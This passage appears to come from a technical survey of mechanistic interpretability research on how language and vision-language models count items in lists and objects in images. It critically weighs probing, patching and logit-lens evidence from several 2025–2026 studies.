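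Many heads showed high attention, but far fewer had an effect when blocked. Hasani and colleagues suggest that parallel routes make up for a blocked head, so a head with no effect may still carry the count in normal use. Blocking several heads together would show how much of the count's transfer depends on them. These experiments also cover only prompts in which the model writes intermediate counts, and nobody has shown that head 13 fetches the total when Qwen2.5-7B answers without writing them.

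The model may struggle to add up the parts in a single pass partly because it runs short of layers. Attention from the written counts to the list peaks in layers 19 to 23, and so does attention from the final answer to the written counts. When the counts are written out, the model can use these layers to fetch each number, then use them again at a later token to collect the numbers for the sum. In a single pass, it would have to fetch several counts from the list and add them in the few layers that remain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much better with the same number of layers, so training must matter too.

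### Replacing a written count

When the model writes its final total, it attends to the numbers it has written for the parts and only a little to the original items. Hasani and colleagues tested whether the total depends on these numbers by swapping activations between two replies.

Suppose the model has written 7, 4 and 8 for one list and 5, 6 and 3 for another. The totals should be 19 and 14. The researchers swapped the activations of the second count, together with the colon and space before it, in layers 18 to 24. The text of both replies stayed the same, so the first still showed a 4 and the second a 6. If the total comes from the activations, the sums should change as follows:

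| | Counts after the swap | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 7, 6, 8 | 19 | 21 |
| Second list | 5, 4, 3 | 14 | 12 |

On average over many pairs of lists, probability moved from the original totals to the new ones. This is good evidence because the hypothesis predicts a specific new total for each list, and damage to the activations would be unlikely to both lower the original total's probability and raise the new one's. The result also shows that the model doesn't recount the items to check the sum, at least not strongly enough to override the swapped number. The digit's original vector is still present in the layers below 18, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the model must read the number for the sum mainly from layer 18 or above. This fits the attention peak in layers 19 to 23.

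The final step, which turns a number in the activations into a word, is probably not specific to counting. In six open models, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* located a part of the last token's vector that carries the answer. The answer builds up there over a few late layers, and removing that part removes the answer. The buildup happens at nearly the same depth when a model only copies or looks up a number given in the prompt, so any machinery specific to counting must come earlier.

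### Counting scattered records with and without reasoning

In a September 2026 study, Shan and colleagues had models count records scattered through long passages. The records themselves, rather than artificial bars, provided landmarks, because each one gives a named city a score. The study compared direct answers with answers after written reasoning in twelve groups of models. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. They studied internal mechanisms in two small models, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) and Gemma-4-E4B (about 4 billion effective parameters), on passages of about 10,000 tokens.

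Without reasoning, heads at the answer position attend to most of the records at once. To find out which layers move information out of the records, Shan and colleagues replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length, then restored the original activations at those tokens one layer at a time. Restoring layer 1 reduced the counting error by about half of the true count. The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma. After those layers, the model no longer needed most of the information stored at the records.

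When the models use reasoning, they list the records one after another. Just before the model writes a city, certain heads direct most of their attention to the next record in the passage. In one example from Qwen3-8B, the next record received about 90% of a head's attention to records at each of three successive steps. Disabling these heads increased the rate at which the model missed the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 for random heads in the same layers. Each model was tested on only ten transitions between records.

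Shan and colleagues then erased activations after the reasoning was complete, to see where the total comes from. Erasing the records in the passage left accuracy unchanged, at 97% in Qwen3-8B and 70% in Gemma. Erasing the written list lowered it to 1% and 15%. As in the experiment with swapped part counts, the models read the total from their own text and no longer need the original items. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes a similar shift on a task with letters. When the model answers directly, it attends most to the latest letter, but after reasoning, part of its attention goes to the counts it wrote along the way. The paper illustrates this with only a few selected cases.

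Models can count by writing lists without a dedicated reasoning mode. When Shan and colleagues turned that mode off and told the models to list the records as unnumbered bullets before giving the total, Qwen3-8B gave a complete list and the right total on 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma did so on 229. They also trained two small transformers from scratch to count letters. The one with written lists in its training data learned to write them and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 21% for the other.

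### Transplanting the state of a list in progress

A model writing such a list has to keep track of how far it has got. To test whether its activations hold this information, Shan and colleagues moved them from one point in the list to another. They used lists without numbers so that the model couldn't read its progress from the text.

In one experiment, the researchers copied the activations from the sixth item of the model's list to the fifth. If the model uses these activations to track its place in the list, it should skip the sixth record and continue with the seventh. The patch covered most or all of the item's tokens at a single layer, 19 in Qwen3-8B and 21 in Gemma. Qwen3-8B skipped the sixth record in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers put back the fifth item's own activations instead, Qwen3-8B skipped it in 0 trials and Gemma in 2. After a successful skip,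 the next record was also correct in 24 of 24 cases for Qwen3-8B and 20 of 21 for Gemma, without further patching.

Replacing an item's activations with those from an earlier item worked less well over several steps. When the sixth item's activations are placed at the seventh, the model should repeat the seventh record and then continue to the eighth. Qwen3-8B repeated the record in 29 of 30 trials but continued correctly in only 5 of those 29. Gemma repeated it in 22 trials and continued correctly in 18. Shan and colleagues suggest that repeating a record may prompt Qwen3-8B to recheck its work or start again.

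Shan and colleagues call the transplanted activations counter states, but the experiment doesn't show that the activations hold a number. The sixth item names a city, and its activations surely encode that name. A model that looked for the record after that city would skip to the seventh record without any count. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the patches carry the content of the record along with the model's progress. Patching only the item's last token, which would carry less of that content, had a smaller effect.

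The test also measured only which city came next, not whether the final total changed. If the model skipped one record and still gave the full count, the transplanted state would have carried a number separate from the list. If the total fell by one, the model could have just counted the cities it had written. Using the same city for every item would remove the name as a cue, but it would also bring back the identical items that make written counting difficult.

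## Why a model can hold the right count and give a wrong one

Llama-3.2-1B answers "8" when a prompt repeats the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how often it appears. A linear probe on the model's activations still predicts the right number to within a fraction of an item. Three papers from spring 2026 conclude from cases like this that the model has the right count but fails to carry it through to the output, though they disagree about where the failure occurs. Venkatesh attributes the error to a single MLP block in the late layers, and Garcia attributes it to the output head. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, study the counting of letters in words and attribute the error to several components in the last layers.

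All three papers are preprints, and two have a single author. The opposing view is that models fail on large counts because they have too few layers. It comes mainly from the follow-up study by Hasani and colleagues, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

### A late MLP block that writes the wrong number

Venkatesh gave five small models lists of ten words. The right answer is always 10, and the models answered as follows:

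| Model | Layers | Repeated word, spaces | Repeated word, commas | Different words, spaces | Different words, commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Commas restore the right answer in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Llama-3.2-1B, which does worse with them on different words. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B conflict, because no separator restores the right answer in a later test in the same paper. Each result also comes from a single prompt. Venkatesh ran each prompt ten times, but the models always chose the most probable word, so every run had to give the same answer.

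To find out where the 8 comes from, Venkatesh applied the logit lens on entry to each layer, after the attention heads and after the MLP block. In layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number is 12 on entry and after the attention heads, but 8 after the MLP block. It stays at 8 until the output.

The MLP block therefore seems to write the 8, but it replaces a 12, not a 10. The lens reads 12 on entry to the block for every list of 8 to 15 apples. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the block responds to the format of the list and doesn't count. But it also means the lens never shows the model about to give the right answer of 10, although 10 is among the five top-ranked candidates from layer 14 on. The 12 may not mean much, since the lens is unreliable for counts and reads 5 and then 3 in the layers just before.

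The more direct test is to disable the block. Venkatesh set its output to zero in Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the wrong answer settles at layer 26, Venkatesh tried both zeroing that layer's MLP output and replacing it with its average over lists of different words. The table shows the models' answers:

| Apples | 1B, intact | 1B, layer 14 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 averaged |
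|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the block never produced a right answer, and at eight apples it made a right answer wrong. It changed the answer on the longer lists, so the block does affect the output. But at ten apples the answer stayed at 8, so some other part of the model must also be able to produce the 8. This is hard to reconcile with Venkatesh's description of the block as a necessary component.

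The evidence is better in Llama-3.2-3B. For ten apples, the lens shows 14 at layer 22, 10 at layers 24 and 25, and 14 again at the MLP block of layer 26. The right answer seems to come before the wrong one, although the lens also shows 10 at that point for lists of 11 and 12. With the averaged output, the model is right at 8, 9 and 11 apples and off by one at 10 and 12. However, this model answers 11 for lists of ten different words, so if the average was taken from such lists, the 11 may have come from the average.

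### How the format changes the answer

In Llama-3.2-3B, whether the MLP block of layer 26 helps or harms the count depends on the separator between items. When spaces separate ten apples, the block raises the raw score of 14 relative to that of 10 by 1.75. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate them, the block lowers the relative score of 14 by 2.1 to 4.1, and the model answers 10.

The wording of the question also matters. With spaces, the model answers 14 when told to count the number of times "apple" appears, 10 when asked how many times the word appears, and 8 when told to count "apple". The block still pushes towards 14 by 1.06 in the version that gets the right answer, so its push alone doesn't determine the answer.

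Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X". For ten copies of the digit 1 or 0 it correctly answers 10, and for ten 7s it answers 9. Venkatesh infers that the model has learned to associate lists of repeated words with a particular number. However, the answers start to rise again beyond about 30 items, and Llama-3.2-3B gives answers above 40 for lists of 35 to 40.

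The evidence that these models hold the right count comes from probes, which may be measuring the length of the prompt instead. Venkatesh reports that in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's average error is 0.09 to 0.25 items for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words, even though the model miscounts ten repeated words and correctly counts ten different ones. Venkatesh takes this as proof that the failure comes after the count. But a probe that measured length would show the same pattern, because only the length varies in a row of identical words.

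### The count direction and the output head

Garcia's explanation concerns the last step, where the model scores each word in its vocabulary. The output head of Qwen3-8B has a row of 4,096 weights for each word, and the word's score is the dot product of its row with the last token's vector. Garcia measured the cosine between the rows for numbers and the direction along which a linear probe reads the count. The average size of the cosine was 0.016, and it was at most 0.032 at every layer. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count in a direction that the output head doesn't read.

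Cosines this small are normal for unrelated directions. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions varies around 0 with a standard deviation of

1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

The average size is slightly smaller, about 0.012. Nearly all random pairs are within 3 degrees of a right angle, and 0.032 is only two standard deviations from zero. Garcia also tested for a difference from random directions and found none. The measurement therefore shows no special relation between the probe's direction and the number rows, and it doesn't show that anything blocks the count.

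A direction that stores the count in an early layer doesn't need to align with the output head's vectors for number tokens, because the output head reads only the vector that leaves the last layer. Suppose layer 2 stores the count along some direction, and an MLP block in layer 25 reads it and adds a vector that favours "5" when the count is 5. The cosine between the layer 2 direction and the output head's vectors could be 0, and the model would still answer correctly.

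The comparison is fairer in the last five layers, where Garcia tried four ways of finding the count direction. Two gave cosines of 0.011 and 0.016, well within the range expected by chance. The other two, based on differences between average activations and on PCA, gave 0.038 and 0.040, about two and a half times the standard deviation.

Comparing the direction with one row at a time can also miss a useful relation. The rows for the nine digits have an average cosine of 0.735 with each other, so much of each row raises the scores of all digits together, and the choice between digits depends on how the rows differ. Garcia gives an example from another task, where the model has to find the largest number in a passage. The probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.019 with the individual digit rows, but 0.088, far above chance, with a direction that captures their order. Comparing with the order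 direction would be more informative for counting too.

Other results in the paper cast doubt on whether low cosines cause the wrong answers. Qwen3-8B is right 88.7% of the time on more natural passages, but the average cosine there is 0.015, the same as on the passages where it fails. Fine-tuning the digit rows on counting examples raised accuracy from about 25% to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, still within the range of chance.

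### Retraining the digit rows or the attention heads

Garcia also tried to repair the model. One repair retrains only the nine rows of the output head that belong to the digits 1 to 9, which is 36,864 weights. The other uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. Garcia applied it to the query and value weights of the attention heads in all 36 layers, with 7.67 million trainable weights. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

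| Version of Qwen3-8B | Only digits allowed | First token, any word allowed | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Nine rows retrained | 60.7 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention adapted | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |

Guessing among nine digits would give about 11%. The 60.3% comes from a separate version of the repair, trained to rank digits above other words.

The repaired model tends to start its replies with words, such as "Let's see", and the new rows have no effect on the count unless it writes a digit. In a related test, none of its replies contained a digit within the first eight tokens, so the 0% in free generation doesn't mean that it gives wrong numbers. When Garcia allowed only digits during generation, the repaired model was right 59.2% of the time.

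Much of the unmodified model's failure seems to be of the same kind. Its accuracy in free generation is 0.1%, 7.2%, 25.5% or 38.8%, depending on the wording and on how many tokens it may write. The tokens that compete most strongly with the digits are spaces, line breaks and punctuation, and writing a space before the number isn't a counting error. The 13.7% accuracy with only digits allowed may also mislead, because when the model was about to write a word, the digits' scores need not reflect the number it would give later.

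Retraining the rows amounts to fitting a new classifier to the last token's vector. It succeeds if the vector contains the count, whatever caused the original errors. The 60.7% is therefore good evidence that the vector contains much of the count, but weak evidence that the old rows caused the errors. The new rows can also lower accuracy, which fell from 91% to 45.6% when Garcia put rows trained on the artificial passages into the model in its normal chat format.

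The repair works much better for some counts than others:

| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after retraining the rows (%) | 92 | 100 | 80 | 51 | 40 | 37 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

Garcia attributes the decline to competition from other words, which is stronger for the larger digits. But these scores compare only the nine digits with each other, so other words can't have interfered. Competition also doesn't explain why accuracy recovers at 9, the digit that ranks lowest in the full vocabulary. Confusion between neighbouring counts seems more likely, since 9 has a neighbour on only one side. A linear probe is at least 97% accurate on almost every count, so the counts can be told apart from the activations, but perhaps not easily with one row per digit.

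The 83.1% for adapted attention is an average over five training runs on a mix of counting things, counting letters and adding, with results from 71.5% to 89.0%. Three runs on counting things alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%, so training fixes this failure quite easily. After training, the count direction at layer 2 was as unrelated to the digit rows as before, with a cosine of 0.007, so the model learned to give the right count without realigning that direction.

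Garcia takes the success as evidence that the attention heads had failed to pass the count on. A comparison in a single training run doesn't support this, since adapting only the MLP blocks gave 96.0% accuracy, while adapting the queries and values gave 63.5%. Garcia argues that the MLP version works differently, because the lens ranks the right digit only 3,384th at the end of the prompt. But a model that is right 96% of the time can evidently output its count, and the low rank may just mean that it writes something else before the digit.

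### Suppression in letter counting

Datta and colleagues have models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The numbers are smaller, but the task is harder because a word may be a single token, in which case the model doesn't receive its letters separately and must have learned the spelling. The 10,000 prompts have counts of 1, 2 and 3 in equal proportions, so chance accuracy is 33%.

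Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all score close to chance, and their instruction-tuned versions reach only about 40%. Qwen and Gemma models answer "1" to almost everything, while Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly over the three numbers.

Linear probes are much more accurate. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on unseen words. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy is above 90% for single tokens in the early layers, above 80% at the last token of the word, and below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model answers. So some of the information is lost between the word and the answer. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could partly predict the count from word length.

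To find out what happens to the rest, the researchers used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers. They measured the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right answer, and how much each component widened it. In percentage points:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, second-to-last layer | 4 | about 0 |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
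| MLP block, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues call these components a negative circuit that suppresses the right answer. Their measure alone can't establish this because they looked only at wrong answers, where the gap has to end up positive and so must grow somewhere in the model.

The gap can also grow while the right answer becomes more likely. In a hypothetical example, before the last layer the model gives the wrong number a 2% probability and the right one 1%, with the rest spread over other words. If the last layer raises these to 60% and 30%, the gap grows from 1 to 30 points, but the wrong number is still twice as likely as the right one. The published figures for Qwen2.5-3B suggest a similar pattern. The last layer raises the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points and widens the gap by about 17. If the two figures are comparable, the right answer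 gained about 13 points.

Activation patching gives more direct evidence, but the effects are small. The researchers paired prompts that differ in the word, the letter or both, such as counting the a's in "apple" and in "ada". They copied activations from a run in which the model favored the right answer into the other run and measured how much of that preference returned. Recoveries from patching attention heads were below 5% and scattered over many layers. No head had an attention pattern that would explain how letter information gets from the word to the answer.

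One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had the opposite effect, of about −10% to −15%. Copying its activations from the successful run made the right answer less likely, as one would expect if the head suppresses that answer. Datta and colleagues place this head in the final layer but label it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers. Their summary figures for the MLP blocks come only from the lens. They do not report testing whether disabling any of these components restores the right answer.

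### Late MLP blocks in larger models

Late MLP blocks also contribute to errors in larger models, but the errors take different forms. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models identical lists of 3 to 15 items. The table shows results for six of the models. The second column is accuracy on lists of common words. The third is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points.

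| Model | Right answers (%) | Even minus odd | Wrong answers that are too low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58 | +36 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | +40 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86 | +10 | 11 |
| Gemma2-27B | 38 | +24 | 94 |
| OLMo2-32B | 30 | +5 | 95 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 43 | −24 | 99 |

The oddest case is Qwen2.5-32B, which in one comparison was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of the lists of eleven. For eleven items, after writing the first "1", it gives "2" a probability of 0.885 as the next digit and "1" a probability of 0.111, so it usually answers 12. Its base model is already biased toward even numbers, and training it to follow instructions strengthens the bias.

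When the answer was wrong, probes still predicted the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most frequent length. As in other studies of such lists, a list's length and its count are the same here. The lens also shows that the right digit gains probability in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-32B and loses it in the late layers.

A late MLP block evidently contributes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't simply overwrite the right answer. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed the contribution of one such block by multiplying its output by −0.5. This corrected 20% of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma2-27B, even though Gemma makes the same kind of error. In Qwen2.5-32B, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong.

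In *Count Me If You Can*, listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bai and Mehrotra report a better result from suppressing late MLP blocks in two models of about 30 billion parameters. This raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing accuracy on low counts. They also found that, near the output, the average activations for neighbouring large counts are three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts.

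Late MLP blocks may appear in so many of these studies because they are where models normally produce a numerical answer, as Stolfo and colleagues found for arithmetic. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP block that writes the correct 10 for ten different words is only two layers above the one that writes the 8 for repeated words. Finding the wrong number in such a block shows where the model produces it, but the cause may be in the block's input. Garcia's misaligned direction could fit the same explanation, since a late MLP block is a natural place to turn a stored count into a digit prediction. If that step failed, the same error would look like an unreadable count under one method and an overwritten count under another.

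### Too few layers or a count lost late

The depth account makes one surprisingly good prediction, for Venkatesh's smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. At the pace extrapolated from Qwen2.5-7B, a 16-layer model would reach 1 + (15 − 5) × 8/11 ≈ 8 by layer 15, and Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8 for ten apples.

This is probably a coincidence, because nothing about the pattern suggests a shortage of layers. The same model answers 10 for ten different words and for ten zeros. Qwen2.5-1.5B answers 8 and Qwen2.5-7B answers 10 for the same ten apples, although both have 28 layers. Llama-3.2-3B also has 28 layers but answers 14, and a counter that ran out of layers should give too low a number. These are single prompts, though, and answers that vary between 8, 10 and 14 might not come from reliable counting in any format.

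Depth can't explain the other short-range failures either. Counting to three takes at most two updates, so Datta and colleagues' models have plenty of layers for it. A lack of layers also wouldn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B fails on eleven items but does much better on twelve.

For long lists, it is less clear that the model holds the right count at all. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, linear readouts gave the exact number at most 11% of the time beyond a model's counting capacity, less often than the model's own answers did. Even below that limit, the readouts were typically off by more than half an item in most of the places tested. The low accuracy beyond the limit may be partly because readouts fitted to shorter lists extrapolate badly. Bai and Mehrotra, by contrast, found that large counts remained linearly recoverable when the model answered wrongly, though a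 count can be recoverable to within a few items without being recoverable exactly.

So both views could be right for lists of different lengths. On lists of up to about 15 items, many errors depend on the format or on a bias toward certain numbers, and the activations often contain enough information for a correct answer. On lists of several dozen, the count itself may be too imprecise to give an exact answer, either because the model's depth is limited or because neighbouring counts lie too close together. The studies of late errors provide little evidence about these longer lists, and the evidence for a depth limit comes mostly from lists with one kind of separator.

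Changing the separators would be an easy way to test which explanation applies at a given list length. If a model miscounts 25 apples separated by spaces but counts them correctly with commas, it has enough layers for 25 items, so something else causes the error with spaces. If it fails at about the same length in every format, and changes to its late layers only replace one wrong number with another, it becomes more plausible that the model doesn't hold the right count. The frontier model that counts to 89 with commas counts only to 19 with section signs. A lack of layers can't explain its failure at 20 with section signs, but it might explain its failure at 90 with commas.

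## Counting objects in images

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Asking it to count five circles in an image is much like asking a text model to count five apples in a list, except that a separate network processes the whole image before the language model starts.

### From an image to tokens

A network called the vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A connector then converts the vectors into a form the language model can process. In Qwen2.5-VL, the connector merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one token covering 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 144 tokens. The tokens enter the language model row by row, before the question.

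Inside the language model, an image token can use only the tokens before it, but the image encoder has no such restriction. The encoder can pass information from the bottom right of the picture to the top left, although Qwen2.5-VL confines much of this exchange to local windows. The first of five circles may therefore already carry information about the other four, which is impossible for the first apple in a text list. If the encoder had already finished the count, the language model would only need to put it into words, and images would not test whether the language model keeps a running count.

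Images do remove one problem of text experiments, because prompt length doesn't reveal the count when all the pictures are the same size.

### How much the encoder has counted

Probes can recover the count from the encoder's output. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) averaged the encoder's vectors for each image of one to nine coloured shapes, and a linear classifier could determine the count from the average. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) probed the encoders of four models and got better results from an average of this kind than from the last image token. They suggest that information about the count is spread over the whole image.

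But an average over the image's tokens can reveal the number of objects even if the encoder hasn't counted them. If an image has 100 tokens and each object fills one, three objects make up 3% of the average and seven make up 7%. The number of identical black dots in a picture can likewise be worked out from the raw pixels, because the total darkness is proportional to the number of dots. *Counting Circuits* raises a similar objection, noting that linear probes can exceed 99% accuracy on such simple images before the language model has processed anything.

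The same paper includes a probe that avoids this shortcut by averaging only the tokens that contain objects. Its accuracy starts low and rises steeply between layers 15 and 23 of the language model. So the encoder probably makes the total easy to compute without storing it in each object's tokens.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* studies a vision transformer without a language model. The researchers fine-tuned the 12-layer model to count one to ten black squares and rectangles, and it got every training and test image right. It answers from a summary token that collects information from the whole image.

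In one experiment, the first image contained objects A and B and the second only A. The researchers copied the activations at A's token from the first image into the second. Doing this in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2, so A's token must have carried some information about B. It didn't carry a reliable total, because copying one object's activations from an image of three or four objects into an image of that object alone raised the count only to 2. The researchers report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

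They also trained linear probes on the same kinds of token:

| Token | Probe accuracy above 90% | Copying changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Final layers | Early and middle layers |
| Summary | Middle layers onward | Final layers |

Probes can decode the count from the summary token in the middle layers, but copying the token at those layers into the model's run on a target image has no effect, perhaps because later layers keep adding information from that image's own objects. The probe results alone could also wrongly suggest that the model answers from the object tokens in the final layers.

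### What each object carries in the language model

Hasani and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 on pictures of one to nine coloured shapes. Both models count much less reliably in images than in text. Qwen2.5-VL correctly counts every list of one repeated word, but only 31% to 44% of pictures of one repeated shape. InternVL3.5 correctly counts 56% to 94% of those pictures. Many of the causal experiments therefore study a counting process that often gives the wrong answer.

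Zeroing the image tokens lowered the probability of the right number by 0.73 on average, compared with 0.05 for the question tokens. For the image tokens, the drop was 0.95 with one object and 0.45 with nine, probably because the model's confidence is already lower on crowded images. In text, erasing a list of one or two items made almost no difference, possibly because the model estimates small counts from the length of the erased gap. An erased image leaves the same gap whatever it showed, so the large drop for a single object fits that explanation.

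Hasani and colleagues also used CountScope, which transfers activations into a minimal counting prompt, to read the number at each object. They did this for the synthetic shapes and for photographs of repeated objects:

| | 1st object | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, probability of the right place | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Shapes, most likely number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
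| Photographs, probability of the right place | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Photographs, most likely number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The decoded count rises with each object in an image, but far less clearly than in text, where the count at each of the first five apples is decoded correctly with a probability of 1.00. Beyond five objects, the decoded counts become even less clear in images, while in text they stay fairly clear up to nine.

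With shapes, most misreadings are too high. The first object decodes as 2 with a probability of 0.41, although the language model can't have processed a second object by then. The encoder may have supplied information about the second object. Alternatively, the transferred region may have included some background, as it did in a related test, and the background below an object comes after it in the token order. In photographs, later objects tend to decode too low, so neither explanation accounts for all the errors.

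In the photographs that Hasani and colleagues show, the decoded numbers increase from left to right and top to bottom, the same order as the tokens. An encoder that processes the whole image at once would not need to follow this order, so the pattern suggests that the language model does some of the counting as it processes the image tokens.

### Objects and background

The count also appears in parts of the image that contain no objects. Hasani and colleagues transferred either all the object tokens or all the background tokens into CountScope, using images with one to five objects. The table gives the average probability of the right total by image size in tokens:

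| Transferred tokens | 3 × 3 image | 6 × 6 image | 10 × 10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Background | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The background gives a better reading of the count in the larger images, but it also has far more tokens there. If each object fills one token, a 10 × 10 image with five objects has 95 background tokens. In a 3 × 3 image with three objects, the background has twice as many tokens as the objects, yet the objects give the better reading (0.58 against 0.48). A single object token may therefore carry more information about the count than a single background token.

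Background tokens after the last object can attend to every object, so they could hold the total, much as the last comma does in a list. But the model may not use the total stored there. In another experiment, Hasani and colleagues exchanged the last objects of two images. Exchanging two objects in Qwen2.5-VL, with the counting task given before the image, reduced the probability of the old answer to 0.02. If the exchange left out the surrounding background, the old total should still have been available there, and the model did not use it.

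### Copying objects between images

The same exchange supports the idea that the model outputs the largest number it finds. If so, when the last two objects come from an image with fewer objects, the model should output the highest count left in the target image rather than the copied one. The CI score for this case was 0.87 with the task given first and 0.80 with it given last. The evidence for this rule is weaker in text, where the corresponding scores were 0.49 and 0.10, although those scores include a condition that exchanged only commas.

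Continued counting shows a more mixed pattern. Here the last objects of one image replace the first objects of another, and a running count should carry on from the copied ones. These are the CI scores:

| Input and order | 1 copied | 2 copied | 3 copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, question first | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Text, question last | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Image, task given first | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
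| Image, task given last | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The image scores are close to what damage alone could produce, but the separate probabilities are more encouraging. In Qwen2.5-VL, the predicted total reaches a probability of about 0.48 with two copied objects and 0.53 with three. The published figures imply that a perfect result would score about 0.75, because the model gives its answer a probability below 1 even before the patch. The scores for two and three objects are roughly 55% to 70% of that.

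A count finished in the encoder would not explain why the answer continues from the copied objects, so the language model seems to accumulate a count in images too, at least part of the time. Whether the task comes before or after the image also matters little, so the very low text scores with the question last don't reflect a general inability to count before knowing the task.

### From the image tokens to the answer

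In images, as in text, larger counts become decodable with CountScope at higher layers, ranging from about layer 5 to layer 16. This pattern alone doesn't show where the model computes the counts.

*Counting Circuits* uses a method it calls visual activation patching to show at which layer Qwen2.5-VL's answer stops depending on the image tokens. The researchers took 100 pairs of dot pictures, patched one group of tokens at a time between the two pictures in each pair, layer by layer, and checked how often the model's answer switched to the other picture's number.

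The image tokens have a strong effect in the early layers. Their effect falls sharply from layer 15, while the effect of the prompt's last token rises and peaks at layer 23. The question tokens have almost no effect, so the last token seems to take the count directly from the image, as it does from the list in text. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B show the same shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens also lose their influence, but the last prompt token doesn't take over.

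The probe on object tokens improves over almost the same layers in which those tokens lose their influence. This resembles the vision transformer, where the object tokens' count became easy to decode only after it had lost its influence. The loss of influence may also help explain why adding fixed vectors to shift an object's count worked poorly in images. Hasani and colleagues made those edits in layers 21 to 26, and the CI scores for shifts of one to four were 0.47, 0.62, 0.33 and 0.25.

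*Counting Circuits* then patched single attention heads and found that 43 of 784 had a sizeable effect on the answer. Some, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend strongly to the image and produce number words. Others, mainly in layer 26, rely more on information that earlier layers have collected.

Head 13 in layer 22 ranks sixth. 54% of its attention goes to the image, and a trained version of the logit lens gives the right number as its top output 48% of the time. A head with the same number mattered most when Qwen2.5-7B wrote down the count of part of a text list. Qwen2.5-VL's language model started from Qwen2.5's weights, so this may well be the same head doing the same job, if the two studies number heads the same way. That would be good evidence that some of the same components read out counts for both text and images, though it wouldn't show that the models compute those counts in the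 same way.

At the last prompt token, the right number first appears among the ordinary logit lens's ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26. As in text, it becomes the most likely word very late, only in the last two layers (27 and 28).

Researchers have also attributed wrong counts in images to the output layer. In LLaVA-OneVision, Alghisi and colleagues could read the count almost perfectly from the last token's final vector, but the model's own answers were about 30 percentage points less accurate. Retraining only the output layer in five models raised accuracy on synthetic images by an average of 17 points, to 78%, but accuracy on photographs by only 4 points. As with the retrained digit rows in text models, this improvement is only weak evidence that the old output layer caused the errors.

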